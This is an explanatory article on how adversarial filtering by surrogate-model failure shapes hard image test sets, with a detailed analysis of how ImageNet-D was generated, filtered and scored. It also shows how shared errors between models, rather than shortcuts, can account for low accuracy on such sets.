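# Selecting generated images that fool surrogate models when building hard test sets

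## Why test sets are filtered by model failure

Adversarial filtering is a way of building a hard test for machine-learning models. The builder starts with a large stock of examples, runs one or more existing models on them, and throws out the examples those models get right. The remaining examples, usually after people have checked them, become the test. The models used for filtering are called surrogate models because they stand in for all the models the builder cannot run, including ones that do not exist yet. A target model is one that is scored on the finished test but was not used to choose its examples. For image tests, the image pool is everything the builder generated or collected at the start, and the filtered set is what remains.

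Models tend to score low on filtered sets, partly because the builder chose examples that models had failed on. Understanding what else a low score means requires some background on image classifiers, the mistakes they make, and what test builders want.

### Classifiers, CLIP and diffusion models

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The best-known list belongs to ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "computer mouse" and "suspension bridge". The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-ranked label matches the recorded one. Papers on visual recognition still report top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k most often, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026).

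CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images without the labelled pictures of every class that a conventional classifier learns from. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures brings matching images and texts close together in a shared space. To classify a photograph, the user writes a description of each class ("A photo of a cow", "A photo of a ladle") and picks the class whose description lies nearest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification, and it lets the user choose new classes without retraining the model. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026), which tests whether models can match photographs of buildings to plans and drawings, used an open version of CLIP in this way to sort architectural images into floor plans, interiors, exteriors and other categories.

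A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt. In training, it learns to remove artificial noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. This is useful for building test sets because the prompt supplies the label. Someone who asks Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this kind, for "A backpack in the wheat field" can label the result "backpack", and can then ask for a knitted backpack or a leather one. Background, texture and material are nuisances, meaning properties that should not change the object's label. The model does not always draw what the prompt describes, so someone still has to check the images.

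### Shortcuts, and why ordinary tests miss them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. For example, most photographs of cows also show pasture, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that label cows correctly in a field but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Classifiers can also make the reverse error and label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

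Testing usually does not expose this, because the normal practice is to split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. If 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, then about 95% of the cows in the test set do too. A classifier that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass will get those 95% right, so it will score the same on cow pictures as a classifier that recognises cows by their shape and misses one in twenty for some unrelated reason.

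In a toy version of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The task can be solved in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three rules also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so scores on those pictures can't reveal which rule the network uses. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, the network dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned location. People call this a shortcut because they had shape in mind, but nothing in the training pictures marked location as the wrong thing to learn.

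*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) makes the same point in terms of loss, the average penalty for errors. A shortcut solution has a low loss on data like the training data, but a far higher loss than the intended solution on data from a different source. Only data of the second kind can distinguish the two solutions, so a test for shortcuts has to contain examples in which the cue does not predict the label, such as a cow indoors. Adding more examples like the training data will not help.

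### Two reasons to filter

Builders of filtered tests give two reasons for filtering, often in the same breath.

The first reason to filter test sets by model failure is that old tests no longer separate good models from better ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. They mention ImageNet as a similar case in vision.

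ImageNet may be a less reliable test than its scores suggest. Volkov and colleagues relabelled its 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including some on images that contain no object from the 1,000 classes. Excluding those images, they counted 4,150 wrong labels among 48,114 images, so a classifier that always named something in the picture could agree with the old labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, the best model they tested, scores 91.3% against the old labels, but on their figures at least 2.8 points of that score come from images where it repeats the wrong label. Anyone comparing strong image classifiers therefore has good reason to look for a harder test.

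Filtering by model failure is a simple way to get a hard test set. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted academic questions for language models that already scored above 90% on the older standard, MMLU. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed and that went on to expert reviewers. The public test has 2,500 questions. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) filtered more heavily for *KMMMU*. They passed about 68,000 Korean exam questions through four models in turn, dropping whatever each model answered correctly, and ended with 3,466, roughly one in twenty.

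The second reason is that models can use shortcuts. A test overstates what models can do if many of its examples are easy only because a background or a turn of phrase gives the answer away. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) filtered their multiple-choice questions because they wanted wrong answers that a model could not spot from their style. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) give both reasons for filtering their photographs. They argue that ImageNet's test images tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and that cues such as the green pasture around a cow can inflate scores on them.

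### A harder test can still contain the shortcut

Filtering by model failure takes into account only whether the surrogate's answer was right, not why. It removes every image of a cow that the surrogate classified correctly, whether the surrogate recognised the cow's shape or relied on the grass. The images it keeps may show a cow that the surrogate missed because of a strange background, but also a cow that is tiny or half hidden, or a horse mislabelled as a cow. Parikh and García del Castillo y López similarly note that questions all four of their screening models missed could be difficult, ambiguous or invalid, so somebody had to check them.

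A hypothetical example shows how a filter can meet one of the two aims without the other. Take a pool of 1,000 cow pictures, 900 on pasture and 100 elsewhere. Suppose the surrogate relies on grass and gets 880 of the pasture pictures right but only 30 of the others. The filter then keeps 20 pictures on pasture and 70 elsewhere. A target model that labels a picture "cow" only when it detects grass would score 22% on this set, which is the kind of result the filter's builder hoped for. Suppose instead that the surrogate ignores the background and misses 5% of cows in both groups. The filter then keeps 45 pictures on pasture and 5 elsewhere. Pasture pictures make up 90% of this set, just as they did in the pool, so the grass-detecting target scores 90%. Both filtered sets bring their own surrogate's accuracy to zero, but only the first exposes the target's reliance on grass.

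Filtering works against a shortcut to the extent that the surrogate relies on it. The builder generally does not know how heavily the surrogate relies on any given shortcut. If the surrogate is too weak to pick up a cue, filtering leaves that cue in the test set, where stronger models can use it.

One real example comes from law exams rather than images. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, started with 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for testing candidate judges. Some can be answered without reading the question because only one option sounds like genuine law. To remove them, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped every item it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing, so by that measure the giveaway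 was gone. But GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items with the question hidden.

Haiku's filter did catch a real problem, since other models also found the rejected items easy to answer blind. Of the eighteen outside models that Ovcharov scored, fourteen stayed close to chance on the surviving items once he corrected for their habit of favouring certain answer positions, but the other four could still use the cue. Ovcharov attributes this to the filter deleting items that carry the cue rather than deleting the cue from every item. He contrasts his result with a study of British employment tribunal cases by Watson and colleagues, who removed outcome-revealing language from the case texts and found that models could predict the outcomes almost as well as before.

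Diffusion models let a builder request any object in any setting, which can break the link between an object and its usual surroundings across the whole pool before any filtering. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, but CLIP still labelled around 94% of the pool correctly. Its builders then filtered the pool to get a challenging test. For CLIP at least, most of the difficulty came from this filtering, because unfamiliar backgrounds and materials were not enough on their own.

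### From SWAG to model panels

Zellers and colleagues introduced adversarial filtering in 2018 with SWAG, a set of questions about everyday events. Hendrycks and colleagues extended it to images in 2019 with ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to diffusion-generated images in 2024 with ImageNet-D. By 2025 and 2026 it was common to screen questions with a panel, a group of surrogate models whose combined results decide what to keep. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), KMMMU (April 2026) and ARCH-B (September 2026) all did so under different rules. Lee and colleagues dropped a question if any of their four models solved it, while Parikh and García del Castillo y López sent a question to human review if at most two of their four models solved it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, points out that under all such rules the surviving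 set depends on which models were on the panel.

### What a low score leaves open

Suppose a model scores 90% on an ordinary test and 15% on a filtered one. The model may rely on shortcuts that the filtered set exposes, and some of the kept images may have wrong labels. Some of the drop will also be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from how the builder chose the examples, regardless of what the models have learned. Even a surrogate that uses no shortcuts makes some mistakes, and it will score zero on a set containing only the images it got wrong.

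It also matters whether the drop holds for models that were not used in the filtering. Zhang and colleagues look for shared failures, images that every surrogate gets wrong, in the hope that these will fool target models too. The extent to which they do is called transfer. They report strong transfer for their images, as do Hendrycks and colleagues for theirs. Earlier results with text gave little reason to expect this. Hendrycks and colleagues note that examples on which the language model BERT failed did not reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker model. Even strong transfer would not show what caused the drop, because a mislabelled image counts as an error for every model that classifies it correctly.

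## How ImageNet-D was generated, filtered and scored

ImageNet-D contains 4,835 images that Zhang and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1, taking each label from the prompt. An image entered the test after four surrogate models all misclassified it and people checked that it showed the labeled object. For example, one image shows a bench in a swimming pool. One of the surrogates, a large version of CLIP, classified it as "swimming trunks".

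### What the pool contained

ImageNet-D covers the 113 object categories that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, an earlier test made of photographs that workers took in controlled settings. Zhang and colleagues paired every category with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from an existing dataset called Broden. Each prompt varies only one of these properties, which gives 61,811 combinations, 86% of them with backgrounds.

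CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 95.79% on the background pictures in the unfiltered pool, 94.02% on the texture pictures and 93.75% on the material pictures, compared with 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. The pool was therefore easier for this model than ordinary photographs, by about 20 points in the case of ImageNet.

Zhang and colleagues remark that models do worse on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet varies several properties of each photograph at once. The filter may explain this, since ObjectNet's photographs were not selected for fooling models. Judging by CLIP's scores on the pool, the generated images were much easier than ObjectNet's photographs before filtering and harder afterwards.

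Other evidence suggests that generated pictures are not hard in themselves. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used SDXL, a related diffusion model, to generate plain pictures of ImageNet's categories, with no unusual settings. The classifiers they tested lost no more than one point compared with real photographs, and some did slightly better.

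### How much the filter removed

An image was kept only if it fooled all four surrogate models. Three were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14-336px (which takes larger images), and one built on the older ResNet50 design. The fourth was a standard ResNet50 trained to classify ImageNet's categories from labelled photographs.

CLIP ViT-L/14 alone would have removed about 95% of the pool, so the other three models could only filter the remaining 5% or so. At most about 6% of the images in any group could pass. Real photographs pass more often. When Guo (2026) applied the same four-model rule to ImageNet's validation photographs in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, 10.8% passed, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label.

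Zhang and colleagues do not report the size of the pool, but a minimum can be calculated from their other figures. ImageNet-D has 3,764 background pictures, all of which fooled CLIP ViT-L/14. Since that model missed 4.21% of the background pictures in the pool, the pool must have had at least 89,000 of them. Adding the same calculation for the 498 texture pictures and 573 material pictures brings the minimum for the whole pool to about 107,000.

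A separate experiment suggests a slightly larger pool. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned another network on 111,098 generated pictures that the surrogates had classified correctly. If these came from the same pool, it held at least 115,933 pictures, and ImageNet-D contains at most 4.2% of them. The true share is probably lower, because the pool also contained pictures that fooled only some of the surrogates and pictures that people rejected.

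The filter also changed the mix of pictures. The finished test has about 7 pictures for every 100 combinations of object and background, 9 for every 100 combinations of object and texture, and 16 for every 100 combinations of object and material. If Zhang and colleagues generated the same number of pictures for each combination, a picture with an odd material was more than twice as likely to end up in the test as one with an odd background. The test also has many pictures of some objects and few of others.

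### 113 labels or 1,000?

The number of labels a model can choose from affects which pictures count as failures. For example, ImageNet's full list has separate labels for "monitor" and "screen", and calling a monitor a screen is an error only if both are available. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their classifiers chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels or only the 113 in the test.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the conventional networks chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, not just the labels for their 113 categories. They report that a ResNet50 scored 65.82% on ImageNet, while the ResNet50 in Guo's study, choosing among 1,000 labels, got about three-quarters of ImageNet's validation photographs right. Limiting the choice to 113 labels should have raised the score. The lower score makes sense if Zhang and colleagues used only photographs of their 113 categories, which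 may be harder than average, and left all 1,000 labels available.

The evidence that Zhang and colleagues used the longer list for CLIP is weaker. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, a tutorial from the software company Voxel51, Sahota limited CLIP ViT-B/32 to the labels in the test and got 25.07% accuracy, compared with the 21.61% that Zhang and colleagues report. The longer list could explain their lower score, because removing wrong labels can't lower a model's accuracy. But the difference is small enough that different label wording could also explain it.

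### Why four surrogates

To measure transfer, Zhang and colleagues built a series of test sets from the background pictures. The first used images that one surrogate failed on, the next used images that two surrogates both failed on, and so on up to eight. They scored three target models on each set: CLIP ViT-B/16 and two chat models that accept images, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4.

All three targets did worse as the number of surrogates went up. The decline slowed after the fourth surrogate, and Zhang and colleagues built the final test with four. They saw the same trend with textures and materials.

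This is evidence of transfer, but what transferred is less clear. Requiring more models to fail also raises the share of faulty pictures, those that don't show the object in their prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the human check as a later step, which suggests that these sets still contained faulty pictures. The models also weren't very varied, since five of the eight candidate surrogates and one of the three targets were versions of CLIP.

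### Scores on the finished test

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models on ImageNet-D: 17 networks trained on ImageNet, three versions of CLIP and five chat models. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of these models, in percent. The chat models had only two options per picture, which made the task easier, so their scores are not comparable with the others.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
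|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 56.85 | 6.46 | 9.64 | 11.87 | 7.43 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 7.68 | 14.06 | 15.53 | 9.27 |
| ResNet101 | 67.66 | 12.38 | 13.65 | 13.44 | 12.64 |
| ResNet152 | 69.18 | 13.79 | 13.86 | 18.85 | 14.40 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 18.73 | 33.33 | 30.37 | 21.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA (two options) | 79.32 | 52.89 | 40.53 | 36.28 | 49.65 |
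| LLaVA-1.5 (two options) | 89.08 | 73.31 | 67.27 | 67.08 | 71.95 |
| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.77 | 71.81 | 72.48 | 72.50 | 71.96 |

The networks trained on ImageNet scored between 7.43% and 14.4%. The three CLIP targets all scored near 22%, even though three of the four surrogates were CLIP models. Pictures that vary the background make up 78% of the set, so they largely determine the overall score. CLIP ViT-B/32 got a third of the texture pictures right but less than a fifth of the background pictures, and its overall score is close to its background score.

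Zhang and colleagues calculate each model's drop from its ImageNet score. CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, scored 67.95% on ImageNet and 21.9% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 46 points. Between those scores, generated pictures with varied settings replaced photographs, and the filter then removed the easy ones. Separating the two effects would require the target model's accuracy on the unfiltered pool, which Zhang and colleagues report only for CLIP ViT-L/14, a surrogate.

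The same drop can mean different things depending on the model's missing score on the unfiltered pool. If CLIP ViT-B/16 would have scored 90% on the pool, then filtering lowered its accuracy by 68 points, which is more than the whole reported drop. That would be little evidence of sensitivity to backgrounds and textures. If ResNet101 would have scored only 40%, then the move to generated images lowered its accuracy by about 28 points and filtering lowered it by another 27, which would be good evidence of that sensitivity.

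One unusual feature doesn't seem to be enough to bring most classifiers down to 10 or 20% accuracy. Sivakumar and colleagues generated pictures with a single change to the object, its surroundings or the objects accompanying it, and selected those that were hardest for a surrogate model. Four classifiers (ResNet-50, ViT-B, ConvNeXt and a CLIP model) still averaged 77% on them. The comparison is rough because Sivakumar and colleagues used a different diffusion model and discarded pictures in which an object detector couldn't find the object. Zhang and colleagues also applied their filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their target models scored even lower on the ones it kept.

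### A choice of two for the chat models

A chat model might describe a bench as "a wooden seat", which matches no category name, so Zhang and colleagues asked each chat model to name the main object by choosing between the correct label and one wrong label. The wrong label was the one that CLIP ViT-L/14 had ranked highest, which was also CLIP's actual answer because it had misclassified every picture in the test. For the bench in the pool, the options would be "bench" and "swimming trunks".

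Random guessing gives 50% in this two-option format, so LLaVA's 49.65% is no better than chance. If MiniGPT-4 either recognised the object or guessed at random, its score of 71.96% means it recognised the object in about 44% of images. Its ImageNet score of 88.77% would likewise correspond to about 78%, assuming that Zhang and colleagues used two options there as well. The drop would then be about 34 points, twice the 16.81 they report.

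LLaVA scored well below chance, with 40.53% on textures and 36.28% on materials, so it picked CLIP's wrong answer more often than the right one. LLaVA seems to share some of CLIP's mistakes, and this format is particularly good at exposing them.

Multiple-choice scores depend heavily on the wrong options. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that weak ones inflate chat models' results. ImageNet-D's wrong options are strong, but this makes its scores hard to compare with ImageNet scores. CLIP's highest-ranked wrong label is always its first choice on ImageNet-D, but usually its second on ImageNet, because it classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly. If Zhang and colleagues used that label as the wrong option in both tests, ImageNet-D had stronger wrong options as well as harder pictures, and some of the chat models' drop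 in score from ImageNet to ImageNet-D comes from the scoring method.

The order of the options could also matter. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues print puts the correct label first, and they don't mention shuffling. If the correct label always comes first, a model that tends to pick the first option would score higher.

The two formats also mean that chat models and classifiers can't be compared. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9% when it had to rank the correct label above every other label. With two options it would score at least that, and probably more, because it would only have to rank the correct label above one other.

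### Training methods and network designs

Zhang and colleagues also compared a standard ResNet50 with versions trained using SIN, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment, four known methods that alter the training images to make classifiers more robust. All four reduce errors on ImageNet-C, a test that adds noise, blur and other damage to photographs. On ImageNet-D, the standard network scored 10.22% and the others scored between 8.75% and 10.09%, so resistance to blur and noise evidently doesn't carry over to these pictures.

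The 10.22% is odd, because a ResNet50 was one of the four surrogates and a surrogate should score zero on its own failures. Zhang and colleagues must have used a differently trained copy or scored it slightly differently. A network with the same design as a surrogate still did about as well as networks with other designs, so which pictures a ResNet50 gets wrong can't depend on its design alone.

Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, two newer network designs, did better than an older vision transformer on backgrounds but slightly worse on textures and materials. But pretraining ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K, a much larger dataset, improved its results in all three groups, especially on backgrounds.

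### Later scores on ImageNet-D

Classifiers still score poorly on the test. In 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues ran a varied group of them on it, including DINOv2, EVA-02 and SigLIP, and the average score was 19.69%. In a tutorial, Sahota got 41.92% with AIMv2, an image model from Apple that learns by predicting parts of pictures and then their captions. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07% in the same tutorial, but the AIMv2 model was large and the CLIP model was not. AIMv2 may also have scored higher because it is less closely related to the surrogates.

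The largest set of results comes from Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They extracted 1,000 smaller vision transformers from each of three large networks, varying width, depth and other architectural settings. Among those from the smallest network, ImageNet accuracy varied by 1.06 points from best to worst, while ImageNet-D accuracy varied by 9.79. In the other two groups, ImageNet accuracy varied by 2.25 and 0.56 points, and ImageNet-D accuracy by 9.65 and 7.99.

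ImageNet-D can therefore separate models that have almost identical ImageNet scores, which is one purpose of a harder test. But the top models don't necessarily rely less on shortcuts. They may just make different mistakes from the four surrogates. Scores on the unfiltered pool would help here too, by showing whether the models already differed before the filter.

None of these three studies tested a current chat model on ImageNet-D. A study that did would need to describe its scoring carefully, because answering in free text, choosing from 113 labels and choosing between two differ greatly in difficulty.

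### Newer tests built from generated failures

Some later work uses a classifier's failures while creating the pictures. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) describes RiskyDiff, which produces pictures aimed at a particular classifier. When that classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the pictures also fooled three other networks 39% to 43% of the time, compared with 6% to 8% for an older method, AdvDiff. This transfer was substantial, although the other networks still classified most of the pictures correctly.

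Sivakumar and colleagues stay closer to ImageNet-D but use a less strict filter. They start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and have a language model write ten variations, each of which adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting. A second language model filters out captions that read unnaturally. SDXL generates pictures from the remaining captions, and an object detector filters out those in which it detects no dragonfly. They then select the picture on which a surrogate model has the highest loss and use its caption to start another round, up to three in all.

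The selected image only has to be harder than the other candidates, so it can be chosen even if the surrogate classifies it correctly. ImageNet-D would exclude such an image. This looser rule also means that the surrogate's accuracy isn't fixed at zero. Instead, difficulty increases over the rounds. The four classifiers' average accuracy fell from 77% after one change to 49.5% after two and 24% after three. On the categories that ImageNet-D covers, the target models averaged 11.77% after three rounds, compared with 19.69% on ImageNet-D.

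This design allows a comparison that ImageNet-D lacks. Sivakumar and colleagues looked for pictures that six different surrogates all ranked as the hardest variation of an original image. They then tested three models that had never served as surrogates on these pictures and on the other variations of the same originals. The three models were 11.9 points less accurate on the hardest-ranked pictures than on the alternatives when those pictures added a hot-air balloon, 9.4 points less accurate when they added a telephone booth, and 2 to 3 points less accurate when they added a room, a chandelier or a ceiling.

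That is transfer measured against a fair baseline, and it is much smaller than the drops from ImageNet to ImageNet-D. Even the 11.9 points may not be due to a shortcut. ImageNet has a "balloon" category, so a model that labels a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon as "balloon" has correctly identified an object in the picture. In a separate analysis, adding a second object lowered accuracy more than changing the first object's appearance or setting.

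*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) has a stricter control, though it uses cut-out photographs rather than generated pictures. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and divided 40 classifiers into two halves. Li used one half to find the hardest matching of objects with backgrounds, which included trucks on the sea and airplanes on buildings, then tested classifiers from the other half on new photographs. These classifiers averaged 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were matched at random and 43.7% with the hardest matching.

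The 6.6-point difference can't come from selecting individual pictures that happened to fool a model, because Li chose only which objects to match with which backgrounds and then applied that matching to new pictures. Most of the difference came from trucks and airplanes. When Li left out those two objects and their backgrounds, the hardest matching of the rest still lowered accuracy, but the size of the drop was too uncertain to meet the study's standard for transfer.

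## What keeping only failures does to an accuracy score

When a test contains only images that the surrogates got wrong, a target model's score depends on how many of those errors it repeats, whatever their cause.

### Accuracy as overlap between errors

Write P(...) for the share of the image pool that fits a description. The filter keeps the images that all the surrogates get wrong. Among those, the target's error rate is the share that it gets wrong too, so its accuracy on the filtered set is

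1 − P(target wrong and all surrogates wrong) / P(all surrogates wrong)

The numerator is the share of the pool on which the target and every surrogate fail, and the denominator is the share that passes the filter.

If the target model is itself one of the surrogates, it scores zero however good it is, because the filter keeps only images it got wrong. If the target's errors are independent of the surrogates' errors, it is no more likely to fail on the kept images than on any others, so it scores the same on the filtered set as on the whole pool.

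If the surrogate and the target are each 95% accurate on a pool of 10,000 images, each gets 500 wrong. The filter keeps only the 500 images that the surrogate gets wrong. If the models' errors are independent, the target misses 5% of the kept images, or 25, and scores 95%. If both models get the same 390 images wrong, the target gets only 110 of the 500 right and scores 22%.

The target is equally accurate on the pool in both cases. In the second case, more of its errors are among the kept images, so it gets 98.8% of the discarded images right instead of 95%. A fall from 95% to 22% therefore measures how much the two models' errors overlap, whatever the reason for the overlap.

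A model's score on a filtered set tells us very little about its accuracy on the pool before filtering. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D, so it misclassified about 3,776 of the 4,835 images. The pool held at least 107,000 images, so these errors make up at most 3.5% of it. If the model classified all the images outside ImageNet-D correctly, it was at least 96.5% accurate on the pool. If it misclassified all of them, it was about 1% accurate. We can rule out the second possibility only because of CLIP's results on other tests.

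### Difficulty alone can produce the curve

Models' errors can overlap heavily even if no model uses a shortcut. It is enough that some images are harder than others.

Suppose that in a pool of 100,000 images, every model gets the same 92,000 right and the same 2,000 wrong, and each model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 6,000 right. Every model is then 95% accurate on the pool. The table shows which images a filter keeps and how a fresh model scores on them.

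| Surrogates | Hopeless images kept | Coin-flip images kept | Fresh model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 6,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 21% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 750 | 14% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 375 | 8% |
| 8 | 2,000 | 23 | 1% |

Each extra surrogate removes half of the remaining coin-flip images and none of the hopeless ones. The fresh model gets half of the coin-flip images right, so its score falls as they disappear, even though no image has become harder. Hopeless images go from 2% of the pool to 84% of the filtered set after four surrogates.

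The first surrogate causes by far the largest drop. The next three lower accuracy by 9, 8 and 6 points, and the four after that lower it by only 7 points in total. Zhang and colleagues' curve for ImageNet-D also fell with each added surrogate and flattened after the fourth. A pool with no shortcuts gives a curve of the same shape, so their curve can't show that shortcuts caused the failures.

A falling curve does show that some images are harder than others for models in general. If the pool had no hopeless images, every kept image would be a coin flip, and a fresh model would score 50% however many surrogates the builder added. The exact numbers depend on the mix. With 1% hopeless images and 8% coin flips, models would still be 95% accurate on the pool, but a fresh model would score 17% after four surrogates instead of 8%.

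### How often image models make the same errors

Real models share a large part of their errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in all 2,145 pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent.

These figures give a rough estimate of a filter's effect. The models' average accuracy was 75.6%. If a surrogate and a target both have that accuracy and differ on 15% of images, each is right where the other is wrong on half of those, or 7.5% of all images. The surrogate is wrong on 24.4% of images, so the target gets about 31% of the surrogate's failures right. Filtering ordinary photographs with one surrogate would therefore lower a typical score by about 45 points.

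The four surrogates' errors overlap, so more images fool all four than would if the errors were independent. If four models each misclassified 40% of ImageNet's photographs independently, only 2.6% would fool all four. In Guo's test of the ImageNet-D filter, 10.8% did, even though at least two of the four surrogates misclassify only about a quarter of the photographs.

Two accurate models agree on most images by chance, so raw agreement is hard to interpret. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency, written κ:

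κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means that the models' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

When the surrogate and the target are equally accurate, κ leads straight to the score on the filtered set:

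accuracy on the filtered set = accuracy on the pool × (1 − κ)

In the example with 390 shared errors, κ is 0.77, and 95% × 0.23 again gives 22%. This overlap is high but realistic. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ImageNet-trained networks and found a κ of 0.793 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, although the two differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect.

People and networks made quite different errors. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but was only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. An image that every network in a panel misclassifies can therefore be easy for a person, as test builders hope when they ask people to check the labels.

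To find the source of the overlap, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of a ResNet-18 with a different architecture, optimiser, learning rate or order of training images. κ stayed around 0.7 whichever they changed. The networks were about 69% accurate, so by the formula above, one network would score about 21% on the images another got wrong.

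Thirteen networks in one comparison all classified the same 48.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. Meding and colleagues then tested eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP and a network that uses only small patches of the image. At least ten of the eleven classified 46% of the photographs correctly, and at least ten misclassified another 11.5%. If all photographs had been equally hard and all errors independent, there would have been almost no photographs that every model got wrong.

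When Meding and colleagues removed both groups, κ fell close to zero for many pairs of models. It had to fall somewhat, because they removed only photographs on which the models agreed. But the models could still have agreed on the remaining photographs more often than chance, and many pairs hardly did. Their photographs resemble the made-up pool of hopeless, coin-flip and easy images, but with a much larger middle group.

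People can often tell which images are hard for the networks. Shown one photograph that the networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, people picked out the easier one 81% of the time. They may still classify the hard ones correctly. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that, on every dataset examined, three deployed models failed together more often than its baseline predicted, but that the shared failures on one dataset, FER+, did not appear harder for people to classify.

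The same pattern appears in a different kind of image. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) trained ten models to classify pixels in hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. Fewer pixels fooled exactly six models than fooled nine or ten. All ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes, while the errors that only one model made were spread across the scene.

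Models that answer questions about images also share errors, though apparently less than the older classifiers do. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of leading models. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, 32% to 37% were missed by both. If the two models were equally accurate, this overlap means each would get about half of the other's failures right. When both failed, they made the same kind of mistake 71% to 76% of the time.

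Models from the same family share more errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. For equally accurate models this correlation equals κ, so a target with 80% accuracy on the pool would score about 26% on the failures of a surrogate from its own family and 38% on those of a surrogate from another family. The 17 models in the study provided about as much independent information as 2.86 independent models would. Four surrogates can likewise provide less information than four independent models, and three of the four used for ImageNet-D were versions of CLIP.

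### The same filter on ordinary photographs

Zhang and colleagues ran a control that helps interpret ImageNet-D results. They applied their filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs and kept those that all the surrogates misclassified, a set they called ImageNet (Failure). The table gives the accuracy of three target models in percent.

| Target model | ImageNet | ImageNet (Failure) | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
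| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA (two options) | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 (two options) | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

All three models scored lower on the filtered photographs than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues consider the scores broadly similar and conclude that failures on generated images transfer to new models about as well as failures on natural ones. They add that generated images cost less to collect. Their conclusion is fair as a claim about transfer. Someone who wants a hard test but has no fresh photographs can build one with a diffusion model.

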